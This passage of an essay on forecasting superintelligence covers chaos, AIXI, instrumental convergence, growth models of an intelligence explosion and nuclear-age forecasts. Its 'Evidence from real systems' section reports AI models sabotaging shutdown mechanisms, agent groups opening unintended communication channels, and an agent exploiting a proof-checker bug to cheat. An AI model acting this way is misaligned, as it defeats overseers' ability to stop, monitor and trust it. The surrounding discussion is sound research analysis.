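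Human brains may also be partly chaotic. In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger and Johnson discuss stories in which a confined AI makes one remark to a visitor that sets off a long chain of events no human could follow. If brains amplify tiny differences, nobody could plan such a chain, however intelligent they were. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, but describe the question as partly unsolved.

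Critics reply that none of this keeps a superintelligence from outsmarting people. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* points out that humans live in the same chaotic world and still make plans that work. A superintelligence's advantage would depend on how much regularity humans have left undiscovered, which can't be learned from chaos theory. An agent can also control systems that it can't predict. A double pendulum swings chaotically, but rapid vibration will hold it upright. Heninger himself observed that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on the flippers and aiming for ramps that return it. Similarly, a commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* wrote that an AI asked to solve a problem would choose a plan that didn't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

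Chaos therefore supports the modest forecast that superintelligences will avoid chaotic systems or tame them. It doesn't show how much better than us they could be at everything else.

### Bounding superintelligence from above and below

Genewein and colleagues suggest narrowing down what a superintelligence could do from two directions. From below, forecasters extrapolate from today's systems. From above, they use AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, which Marcus Hutter, one of the paper's authors, developed. AIXI works like this:

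1. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, including how each one gives out rewards.
2. It gives simpler environments more weight. If the shortest program that describes an environment is K bits long, the environment's weight is 2^(−K).
3. After each observation, it updates these weights by the rules of probability.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the environments.

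The same weights give a measure of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score:

score = Σ 2^(−K) × V.

V is the total reward an agent can expect in an environment, and the sum covers all environments. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. By definition, no agent, including a superintelligence, can score higher than AIXI.

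AIXI sets a limit on how much any agent can learn from a given amount of evidence, on average. Without other information, no agent, including AIXI, can guess a random four-digit code on the first try more than once in 10,000 attempts on average. But no computer can run AIXI, and simple methods of approximating it need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains. AIXI is also the best only on average, so a specialised system can beat it at a particular task. We may learn little about performance in our world from an average over all possible worlds. In its original form, AIXI also can't represent a world that contains itself.

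The approach from below, extrapolating from today's AI, has the opposite weakness: its predictions are more specific but less reliable. Researchers have fitted curves to the performance of small AI models and predicted that of much larger ones remarkably well, although the curves sometimes fail. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that such extrapolations soon become very uncertain, and that a superintelligence might be quite unlike today's systems. Physical limits and extrapolation together leave open almost everything we want to know about superintelligence.

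Even if we had a tight upper bound on a superintelligence's ability, we wouldn't know what it would do with that ability. AIXI maximises whatever reward it gets, and its formula is the same whether the reward is for curing diseases or making park benches.

### Forecasting from goals

In his 1998 comment, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence might aim solely to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, although he couldn't imagine why anyone would build it. He suspected that the makers' values would decide the future, and he turned this suspicion into a forecasting method he called the track hypothesis.

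Bostrom reasoned that a superintelligence would have and keep its makers' values if they avoided serious mistakes, and that its technology would let it reshape the world to match those values. For each value, some state of the world contains as much of it as possible, and Bostrom called these states attractors. Once the world was on course for an attractor, it would continue until it got there. Forecasters would therefore need only a short list of the values that influential people were likely to hold when someone built the first superintelligence. Bostrom also predicted that the superintelligence would expand through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. That forecast doesn't require knowing its values, because more matter would help to maximise almost any value.

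The track hypothesis depends on one set of values winning completely. But influential people disagree with one another, and most of them want many things in moderation. A world built on their compromises would have no obvious state to settle into. A serious design mistake could also put the world on a track that nobody had listed.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence would want. If competent designers give it a goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If its makers copy a human mind, for instance by simulating a brain in detail, it may inherit human motives. Even if we know nothing about its final goals, we can predict that it will pursue whatever would help with most goals.

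Today's AI systems fit the first two grounds poorly. Developers train them on human writing and then reward them for useful behaviour, so they are neither copies of human minds nor machines whose goals somebody wrote down. They have probably inherited some human habits of thought, but it is hard to say which motives, if any, they also inherited. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open problem how to keep AI safe and aligned with human intentions as it becomes superhuman. For now, predictions therefore depend largely on the third ground, which philosophers call instrumental convergence.

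### Instrumental convergence and its critics

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot would win fewer games if someone switched it off or changed its goal, and more computing power would help it win. It therefore has reasons to stay on, protect its goal and acquire resources, although nobody gave it these aims. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and said they would appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

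Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). For example, suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between three others. If we assign values to the four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent will prefer to stay on three times out of four. If staying on left it 99 outcomes to choose from, it would prefer to stay on 99 times out of 100. The agent usually prefers to stay on because that gives it more options, even though it places no value on survival itself.

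This calculation assumes that goals are random, but developers don't choose goals at random. If they train an AI to shut down whenever someone asks, it doesn't matter that most possible goals would lead it to refuse. Defenders can reply that training might fail and could leave an AI with almost any goal. But we can't learn how often training fails, or in what direction, by counting possible goals, because those are engineering questions.

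In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out which choices an agent with random desires would tend to make. He found that it would lean towards choices that left less to chance, preserved its desires and kept more options open later. He found no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources and improving oneself, so even random goals support less than Bostrom claimed. Whether a particular resource keeps options open depends on the agent's circumstances, so a forecaster needs to know about those too.

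Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, which AI systems have not gone through. But Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on an evolved urge. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A better objection is that a modest goal takes few resources. If the robot can stop once the coffee arrives, seizing a power station would cause it trouble without helping it.

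Nielsen raised a related doubt in 1998. He wrote that humans and bacteria can both claim to dominate the Earth because they largely occupy different niches, and that superintelligent machines might likewise have little reason to compete with us. The usual reply is that agents with different goals still need the same energy and matter. This reply is strong if the agents' demands keep growing, as in Bostrom's track hypothesis, but weak if they eventually have enough.

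### Evidence from real systems

Some evidence comes from experiments on current AI models. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models simple tasks and warned them that a shutdown was coming. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks, even when told not to interfere. The same year, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that, in one version of the test, this behaviour disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over the task. Palisade also found that wording made a large difference, but some resistance remained in its experiments.

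The Google DeepMind result is close to what Omohundro described, though people often read it as a refutation of instrumental convergence. The models resisted shutdown because it would interrupt a task, and they stopped resisting when someone explicitly counteracted the behaviour. The result is evidence against the idea that these models value survival for its own sake.

Groups of AI agents have also used methods that nobody asked for. Genewein and colleagues describe several recent incidents in which developers gave a group of agents a goal, an automatic scorer and a lot of computing power. When ordinary approaches failed, the agents began to coordinate and look for alternatives, and sometimes opened communication channels that their developers had not intended.

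But in one case study that Genewein and colleagues cite, by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), knowing an agent's assigned goal was not enough to predict which means it would use. The agents all had the same task, which was to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents, without being told to, denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott.

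All of this evidence comes from systems that people can still stop and retrain, often tested in situations that researchers designed to tempt them. It makes instrumental convergence more credible as a tendency, but doesn't show how strong the tendency will be in a superintelligence.

### What competition would predict

If many agents compete, forecasters may not need to know their goals. Bostrom suggested in 1998 that economic rationality would then make some of their behaviour predictable, although he suspected there might be only one dominant agent.

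Economic competition tends to push prices down toward costs. Suppose an AI lawyer costs $2 an hour to run and clients pay $50. If anyone can start another copy, competitors will undercut each other until the price is close to $2. Human lawyers who do exactly the same work will have to accept that price or find other work. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* develops a whole scenario from this kind of reasoning. The forecast doesn't depend on what the AI lawyers want, but it does depend on anyone being able to run one. A company that owned the only good model could keep charging nearly $50.

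The evolutionary version is about which agents become common. Suppose 99% of agents increase their numbers by 10% each generation, and the other 1% by 12%, perhaps because they spend nothing on leisure or charity. The faster group will make up half the population after about 255 generations. Politicians would have two and a half centuries to intervene if a generation takes a year, but only about eight months if it takes a day. Selection would therefore matter much more among AI systems that copy themselves quickly than among firms or countries today.

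Genewein and colleagues apply similar reasoning to states. States that adopt technologies that increase their wealth and power tend to survive and expand, while those that refuse tend to lose influence or disappear. Rivalry favours such technologies whether or not they are good for people. We would therefore predict that states will find it hard to hold back powerful AI even when most would prefer to.

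But rivals can sometimes coordinate. Nearly every government agreed to phase out the gases that damage the ozone layer, although the gases were useful and a country could have gained by cheating. AI systems might reach agreements more easily than governments do, particularly if they are copies of one another. Genewein and colleagues imagine both a market of very diverse specialists and huge collectives of nearly identical agents that cooperate completely. Evolutionary reasoning would apply among the specialists but would explain little inside a collective, because selection depends on inherited differences.

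Even without an agreement, competition may lead to any of several results. Game theorists have shown that when patient players meet repeatedly, many patterns of behaviour can be stable, from constant conflict to full cooperation. Which one emerges can depend on history and on what the players expect of each other.

Competition and the track hypothesis also lead to opposite forecasts. If one agent wins outright, it can spend its resources on whatever it values, so its values determine what the world looks like. But when many agents keep competing, those that spend heavily on anything except growth grow more slowly than the others, and their values have less and less influence.

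### What forecasters would need to know

Forecasting from limits requires the least knowledge about AI, but forecasters must know that a limit is real and that it will constrain the later world. Researchers can work on both questions now. A proof that some valuable task cannot be approximated well would help forecasters more than another theorem about perfect play in games.

To forecast from goals, we need to know what the most powerful agents will want, or at least whether their wants have an upper limit. We also need to know how much power they will have, because an agent that can't overpower its neighbours often does better by trading with them. Experiments on current models can show which tendencies training removes, but researchers would have to repeat them as models become more capable.

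Forecasts based on competition depend on how many independent agents there will be, how fast they can multiply, and whether they can make agreements that hold. Some of these facts may be visible shortly before AI reaches human level, for example from how far the leading developer is ahead of the others. Decades in advance, they are almost as hard to predict as the outcomes that forecasters want to derive from them.

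## What growth models say about the years after

Almost every forecast based on competition depends on how fast AI systems can improve and multiply once they reach human level. Economists study this with growth models, which use a few equations to describe how research adds to what later researchers can do. These models produce numerical forecasts for the years after human-level AI, but changing a single assumption can change the results enormously.

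### The research feedback loop

Most of these models build on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Its main equation is

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^φ.

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The constant c sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 41% faster.

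The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new research. It is positive if earlier discoveries on balance make later ones easier, negative if later ones are harder because researchers have already made the easy discoveries, and 0 if the two effects cancel out.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as the number of researchers. But suppose AI does all of it on a fixed number of computers, and A measures how much research each computer can do. R then rises in proportion to A, so the equation becomes

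dA/dt = k · A^(λ+φ),

where k is another constant. If λ + φ is exactly 1, A doubles at regular intervals. Above 1, growth accelerates, and below 1 it slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(1−λ−φ) times as long as the one before.

The table shows how many years it takes to reach a given number of doublings, assuming φ is 0 and the first doubling takes a year.

| λ | 2 doublings | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
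|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 20 | 101 |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient, and 20 make it about a million times as efficient. An error of 0.2 in λ can therefore turn a forecast of 20 years into one of seven or of a century. Yet the top and bottom rows differ by only about three months after two doublings, so early progress would hardly show which row we were in. (Although a λ of 1.2 would be unusual, only the sum of the exponents matters here, so a λ of 0.7 and a φ of 0.5 would give the same row.)

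In the top row, the doublings speed up so much that A becomes infinite after 7.7 years, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. The usual view is that the equation might describe part of the path well, then fail when something it leaves out becomes the main influence.

### Measuring the exponents

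Researchers can't observe λ and φ directly. But if technology and research effort have both been growing at steady rates, Jones's equation implies that

λ/(1−φ) = growth rate of A / growth rate of R.

This ratio is the return to research, the number of times technology doubles when research effort doubles. As long as φ is below 1, the ratio is greater than 1 exactly when λ + φ is greater than 1.

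*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that each year AI systems become about 2.5 times as efficient and the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of the two growth rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Tadepalli compares this ratio with earlier estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill; Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden; and Ege Erdil and colleagues.

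| Source | Field | Return to research | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Four of the five ranges include values above and below 1, so they allow both acceleration and slowdown. If we put the ends of Tadepalli's range into the worked example, with φ still at 0, ten doublings take 18 months or 95 years.

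Even an exact measurement of the return would not be enough to predict the pace of progress, because different values of λ and φ can give the same return. A λ of 1.2 with a φ of 0 gives a return of 1.2, and so does a λ of 0.6 with a φ of 0.5, but ten doublings take 5.8 years in the first case and 7.5 in the second. The data also come mostly from human research, so using them to forecast AI research means assuming that AI effort adds to progress in the same way as human effort.

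Genewein and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a race between two exponential trends. Suppose AI raises research effort by 50% a year, while the effort needed for each further advance rises by 40%. After ten years, research moves about twice as fast as at the start. If the effort needed rises by 60% a year instead, research moves about half as fast. Genewein and colleagues warn that margins of error grow so quickly here that a median forecast may be of little use to decision-makers. They recommend running several different models and revising them often as new measurements come in.

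Waiting for visible acceleration may not help much either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the idea of a reproduction number from epidemiology. When the number is above 1, each improvement in AI leads to larger improvements in later development cycles. The number can rise above 1 before anyone notices progress speeding up, and progress can be very fast while the number is below 1, for instance because researchers are unusually productive.

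### Better researchers or just more of them

Jones's equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli points out the odd implication that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

To avoid this, Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that each unit of computing power does on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the research is still held up by the tasks that people must do. Improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

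Tadepalli estimates AI capability from tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of the longest tasks that AI can complete at least half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Since 2023, that length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. The calculation assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, and that real research resembles METR's 96 test tasks.

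The return for capability comes out at 3.45, well above the 1.07 for efficiency. When Tadepalli varied the inputs at random 200,000 times, efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the runs, and AI progress exploded in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges allowed for the inputs. The input that mattered most was the growth rate of efficiency. AI progress exploded in none of the fifth of runs where efficiency grew slowest and in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest. Measuring efficiency more accurately would therefore improve the forecast more than doing the same for anything else in the model.

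Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI could keep its own progress accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They score AI models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Their calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort has also tripled.
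2. Making algorithms three times as efficient adds about seven points to a model's score.
3. If people and computing power stop growing, those seven points must triple research effort by themselves.
4. Each point must therefore make research about 15% more productive.

In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that the company's AI made them four times as productive. Studies in early 2025 had found no clear gain. Anthropic's models gained about 16 points over roughly that period, so each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9%, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain. If their productivity only doubled, each point corresponded to a gain of about 4%.

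But the threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. That figure lowers the threshold to between 7% and 8%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. The gain per point is probably rising too, since early language models hardly helped researchers. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team called their calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

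### Growth in the whole economy

AI could improve very quickly without the economy growing very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad abilities that most jobs require. AI needs only the narrow ones to speed up its own development. They think acceleration is more likely at first in work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics. Forecasters need a model of the wider economy to predict wages or national income.

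Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of steady growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up about 250-fold at the first transition and 140-fold at the second. A third jump of that size would make the economy double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson described this as only a weak suggestion, since the pattern has just two transitions and nobody recorded output in the Stone Age. The pattern doesn't show what would cause the next jump, though Hanson thought machine intelligence was a good candidate.

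In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson suggested how AI could speed up growth. For most of history, greater output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because its owners could use extra output to build more computers, which would run more AI workers. Davidson defined explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30% a year, enough to double it in under three years. He concluded that explosive growth was plausible within the century if AI could replace human workers widely enough.

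*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, tests the same idea against nine counterarguments, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs. They thought most of these were unlikely to prevent explosive growth on their own, but didn't think high confidence in it was justified. Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI then built *GATE* (2025), a model in which investors buy computing power, AI takes over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. Growth in the model can speed up well before AI does every job. Anyone can change the assumptions in an online version, so GATE is more useful for comparing scenarios than for choosing one.

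The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that an acceleration had already begun. If computers can replace most other inputs, productivity growth should rise, and so should the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus found that most of these tests were negative and concluded that no singularity was near. His data end before ChatGPT's release, so they offer little evidence about recent AI. But the tests could give some warning, because the signs should appear before growth becomes explosive.

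MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They reason that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total mental work grows more than 500 times as fast. If AI contributes 1% as much research as people do, and its contribution grows 25-fold a year, it will reach a quarter of the human total after one year and about six times the human total after two. If this growth continued, total research effort would rise sharply very soon after AI's share became noticeable. But the calculation assumes that enough AI work can make up for any weakness in its quality, the assumption Tadepalli rejects.

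### Can acceleration last?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that nobody has justified the growth rates an intelligence explosion would need. Sustained acceleration is rare, so anyone who predicts it needs unusually good evidence. Ideas usually get harder to find, and progress can stall at the slowest step. He also points out that huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady improvement, for example in chess programs and weather forecasts.

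There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, who found that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chips' power takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But AI researchers would be much easier to add than human ones. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, then after about 15 months, running 18 times as many AI researchers would cost no more than running the original number did at the start. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect this obstacle to be fairly minor, at least for the parts of research that require only thought. Their argument depends on computing power continuing to grow, so it applies less to an AI that must keep improving on a fixed number of computers.

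Acceleration also doesn't have to last long to matter. In the bottom row of the worked example, each doubling takes longer than the last, and AI still becomes a thousand times as efficient in 20 years. So Thorstad could be right about the intelligence explosion, and the world could still change a great deal.

His point about steady improvement matters for judging what a thousandfold gain in efficiency is worth. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 50 points to a chess program's rating. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, add 500 points, and the old version would then score only about five points in 100 games against the new one. Steady gains can be decisive in a contest like chess, but in weather forecasting, where chaos limits what anyone can predict, they may add only a few more days of useful forecasts.

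Ord accepts that growth could be extremely fast but doubts that it could approach a singularity. In Jones's equation, each improvement speeds up research instantly. In reality, someone has to train a new model or build a new chip first, and Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, A can't become infinite by any fixed date, however large each improvement is.

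In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, imagined AI researchers who double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no factory can bring out a new generation of chips in less than three months, the speed has doubled only five times after four years, making the computers 32 times as fast. Growth is still rapid after that, with the speed doubling every three months.

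Genewein and colleagues note that AI could also improve without new chips, by writing better code, producing data to train its successors, or dividing work among specialists. Some of these loops may have much shorter generation times. But Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick only the low apples on a tree. A burst of progress may therefore end when the agents have made every improvement they can, unless they also become able to make harder ones.

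### Slow tasks

How much people can slow an automated research project depends on how well its faster parts can make up for its slower ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0, a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a cake needs flour and eggs. The higher the elasticity, the more easily extra work on one task can make up for less work on another.

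Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and has unlimited computing power, while people concentrate on the other 10%. Tadepalli's model then gives these limits on total research output.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum research output, compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times |
| 0.61 | About 370 times |
| 0.83 | About 760,000 times |

Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in GATE, and treats anything from 0 to 0.83 as possible. One uncertain number therefore determines whether human tasks are a severe limit or hardly matter. Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to measure how far research workers can replace computing power for experiments.

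The need for experiments could slow even a project in which AI does all the thinking. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments. Tadepalli's model doesn't include this bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that some better algorithms may work only at a very large scale, so AI might invent them before data centres are large enough to run them.

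Improving one part of a system can also have limited benefits. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI eliminates the computing power needed for one step, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce spurts of growth that fade unless AI starts improving the other step.

Factories, power stations and data centres take time to build, and local people may oppose them. Opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Money may also run short. Investment in AI hardware has grown 2.5-fold a year, a rate that would multiply it almost a hundredfold in five years. That can't continue for long unless AI greatly increases the world's income. Defenders of fast growth reply that AI might do so, and that better software needs no new buildings.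 MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster technological progress to lead to explosive industrial growth too. But machines can't build other machines instantly, so physical growth would probably lag behind growth in software.

### Frictions on the way to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues consider four ways in which AI might go from human level to superintelligence: larger systems, new kinds of algorithm, organised groups of AI systems, and AI that improves AI. Only the first has a long enough record for forecasters to fit curves to. AI that improves AI has no precedent, and new kinds of algorithm are even harder to foresee. The table summarises the frictions that Genewein and colleagues think could slow progress along these paths.

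| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good training data | AI produces data, or learns from simulations and practice |
| Resources | Investment, chips and energy can't keep up | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Current methods | Today's neural networks turn out to be inadequate | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
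| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Cheap AI researchers |
| New concepts | AI trained on human ideas can't form its own | Learning from experiments, or large groups of AI systems |
| Evaluation | Nobody can test superhuman systems quickly and reliably | AI helps to write and run the tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead to limits | Rivalry between companies and states |

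Genewein and colleagues regard the strength of each friction as an open question. To explain the difficulty with new concepts, they imagine a language model trained only on texts from before Isaac Newton. They doubt it could arrive at general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and universal gravitation. If today's AI has a similar weakness, it will have to develop new ideas through experiments. Progress would then depend on how fast laboratories can work, and adding computers would help much less.

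Several of the offsets also depend on one another. Revenue from AI can fund more hardware only if there is enough of it, and there may not be if developers can't test AI well enough to trust it. Most growth models leave out evaluation and deliberate slowdown, since a government's reaction to an accident, for example, is hard to express as an equation.

### Which predictions hold up

The models predict different speeds of growth, but they point to the same quantities to watch. Growth will be faster if research has high returns, if AI can do more of the tasks, and if abundant work can replace scarce work. It will be slower if each new generation of AI takes a long time to build. These predictions are conditional and give only the direction of each effect, but researchers can start measuring the quantities before AI reaches human level.

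The models also fit Max More's point that even very fast minds must wait for their experiments. For the same reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than particle physics and drug development. That forecast doesn't depend on the exact value of λ. As AI makes some work cheap, slow tasks should account for a growing share of research costs.

Dates are much less reliable. Even if we knew when AI would reach human level, a thousandfold improvement could take from 18 months to 95 years, based on the estimates above. The models also can't predict who will gain, partly because most of them treat all AI developers as a single developer.

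Suppose one company is always six months ahead of another on the path in the worked example, and neither copies the other. At first, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. Five years later, it is 2.8 times as efficient if λ is 1.2, but only 1.2 times if λ is 0.8. Nobody can yet measure λ well enough to tell whether the lead would grow or shrink.

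## What was foreseen of the nuclear age, and how the analogy is used

We can check what people predicted about nuclear weapons, although we can't yet check growth models against the years after human-level AI. Before the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, a few novelists, scientists and officials wrote down what they thought a world with such weapons would be like. More than 80 years later, we know how most of their forecasts turned out.

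### Who wrote about the bomb before Hiroshima

The name "atomic bomb" comes from H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914). In the story, a scientist discovers in 1933 how to release the energy inside atoms, and airmen drop atomic bombs on cities in a world war in 1956. The survivors then form a world government. Wells also imagined that a man could carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city.

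The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and the following year thought of a way to release that energy. If a neutron made an atom give off two neutrons, each of those could do the same to another atom, and the reaction would grow like compound interest. Szilard patented this chain reaction in 1934 and arranged for the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret, but he didn't know which element would work.

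Shortly before Szilard had his idea, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". In the version that *The Nuclear Age Begins* reproduces, the remark covers only what people could do with the means and knowledge they had then, though later writers often treat it as a bad forecast. Szilard came to much the same view as Rutherford. In his *Memorandum of Leo Szilard* (1939), which reached President Roosevelt that October, he wrote that until 1939 nobody could have attacked the problem with any reasonable hope of success. The discovery that neutrons can split uranium changed his mind.

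Szilard also wrote most of the *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1939). It warned that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, though it noted that such bombs might be too heavy for aircraft. Seven months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb could be small. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) explained to the British government how to build one and what it would do.

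Robert Heinlein's story "Solution Unsatisfactory" appeared in May 1941, before the United States entered World War II. In the story, an attack on Berlin with radioactive dust ends the war with Germany. A rival power soon has its own dust, and after a four-day war an American officer becomes dictator of the world, because nobody can think of another way to prevent the next attack.

By 1944 some leaders of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the atomic bomb, were worrying about what would follow the bomb. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, sent Secretary of War Henry Stimson a memorandum that discussed hydrogen bombs, the limits of secrecy and the danger of a global arms race (summarised in Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already raised similar concerns with the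 American and British governments in a memorandum, which he quoted in his *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950).

In April 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, estimated the power of the first bombs in *Atomic Fission Bombs* (1945). Two days later Stimson briefed the new president, Harry Truman, from his *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945). In June seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, advised against using the bomb on Japan without warning in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They based this advice on a detailed forecast of an arms race.

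| Forecast | Who and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft will destroy cities with atomic bombs | Wells, 1914 | They did in 1945 |
| Atomic war will lead to world government | Wells, 1914 | There is no world government |
| Bombs may be too heavy for aircraft | Einstein, 1939 | A B-29 carried the Hiroshima bomb |
| 5 kg of uranium-235 can explode like several thousand tons of dynamite | Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | The Hiroshima bomb yielded 15,000 tons but held 64 kg of uranium |
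| Shelters won't work, and the best reply is a counter-threat | Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | Nuclear powers came to rely on deterrence |
| Rivals will soon catch up and fight with the new weapon | Heinlein, 1941 | The first rival caught up in four years, but they never fought a nuclear war |
| The Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years | Bush and Conant, 1944 | It tested one in August 1949 |
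| The Soviet Union will need 20 years | Groves, May 1945 | It needed about four |
| Bombs may ultimately reach 100,000 tons | Groves, April 1945 | The largest, in 1961, reached about 50 million |
| Small nations or groups may build bombs in secret | Stimson, April 1945 | Some small nations did, but no group is known to have succeeded |
| A 20,000-ton bomb may be possible in ten years | Franck and colleagues, June 1945 | The first test exceeded that five weeks later |
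| Without international control, an arms race will start at once | Franck and colleagues, June 1945 | Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima |

### What physics could and couldn't tell them

Frisch and Peierls had to work out how much uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, a bomb would need. Their calculation went roughly like this:

1. A neutron in the metal travels 2.6 cm on average before it splits an atom.
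2. In a small ball, too many neutrons escape through the surface. In a ball with a radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 cm, the new neutrons just make up for the ones that escape.
3. A ball of that size weighs about 600 g, so anything larger will explode.

The true critical radius is about 8.5 cm, four times what Frisch and Peierls estimated, because neutrons travel further between fissions than they assumed. That makes the volume 64 times larger, and uranium is also denser than they thought. The critical mass of a bare ball is therefore about 50 kg, more than 80 times their estimate.

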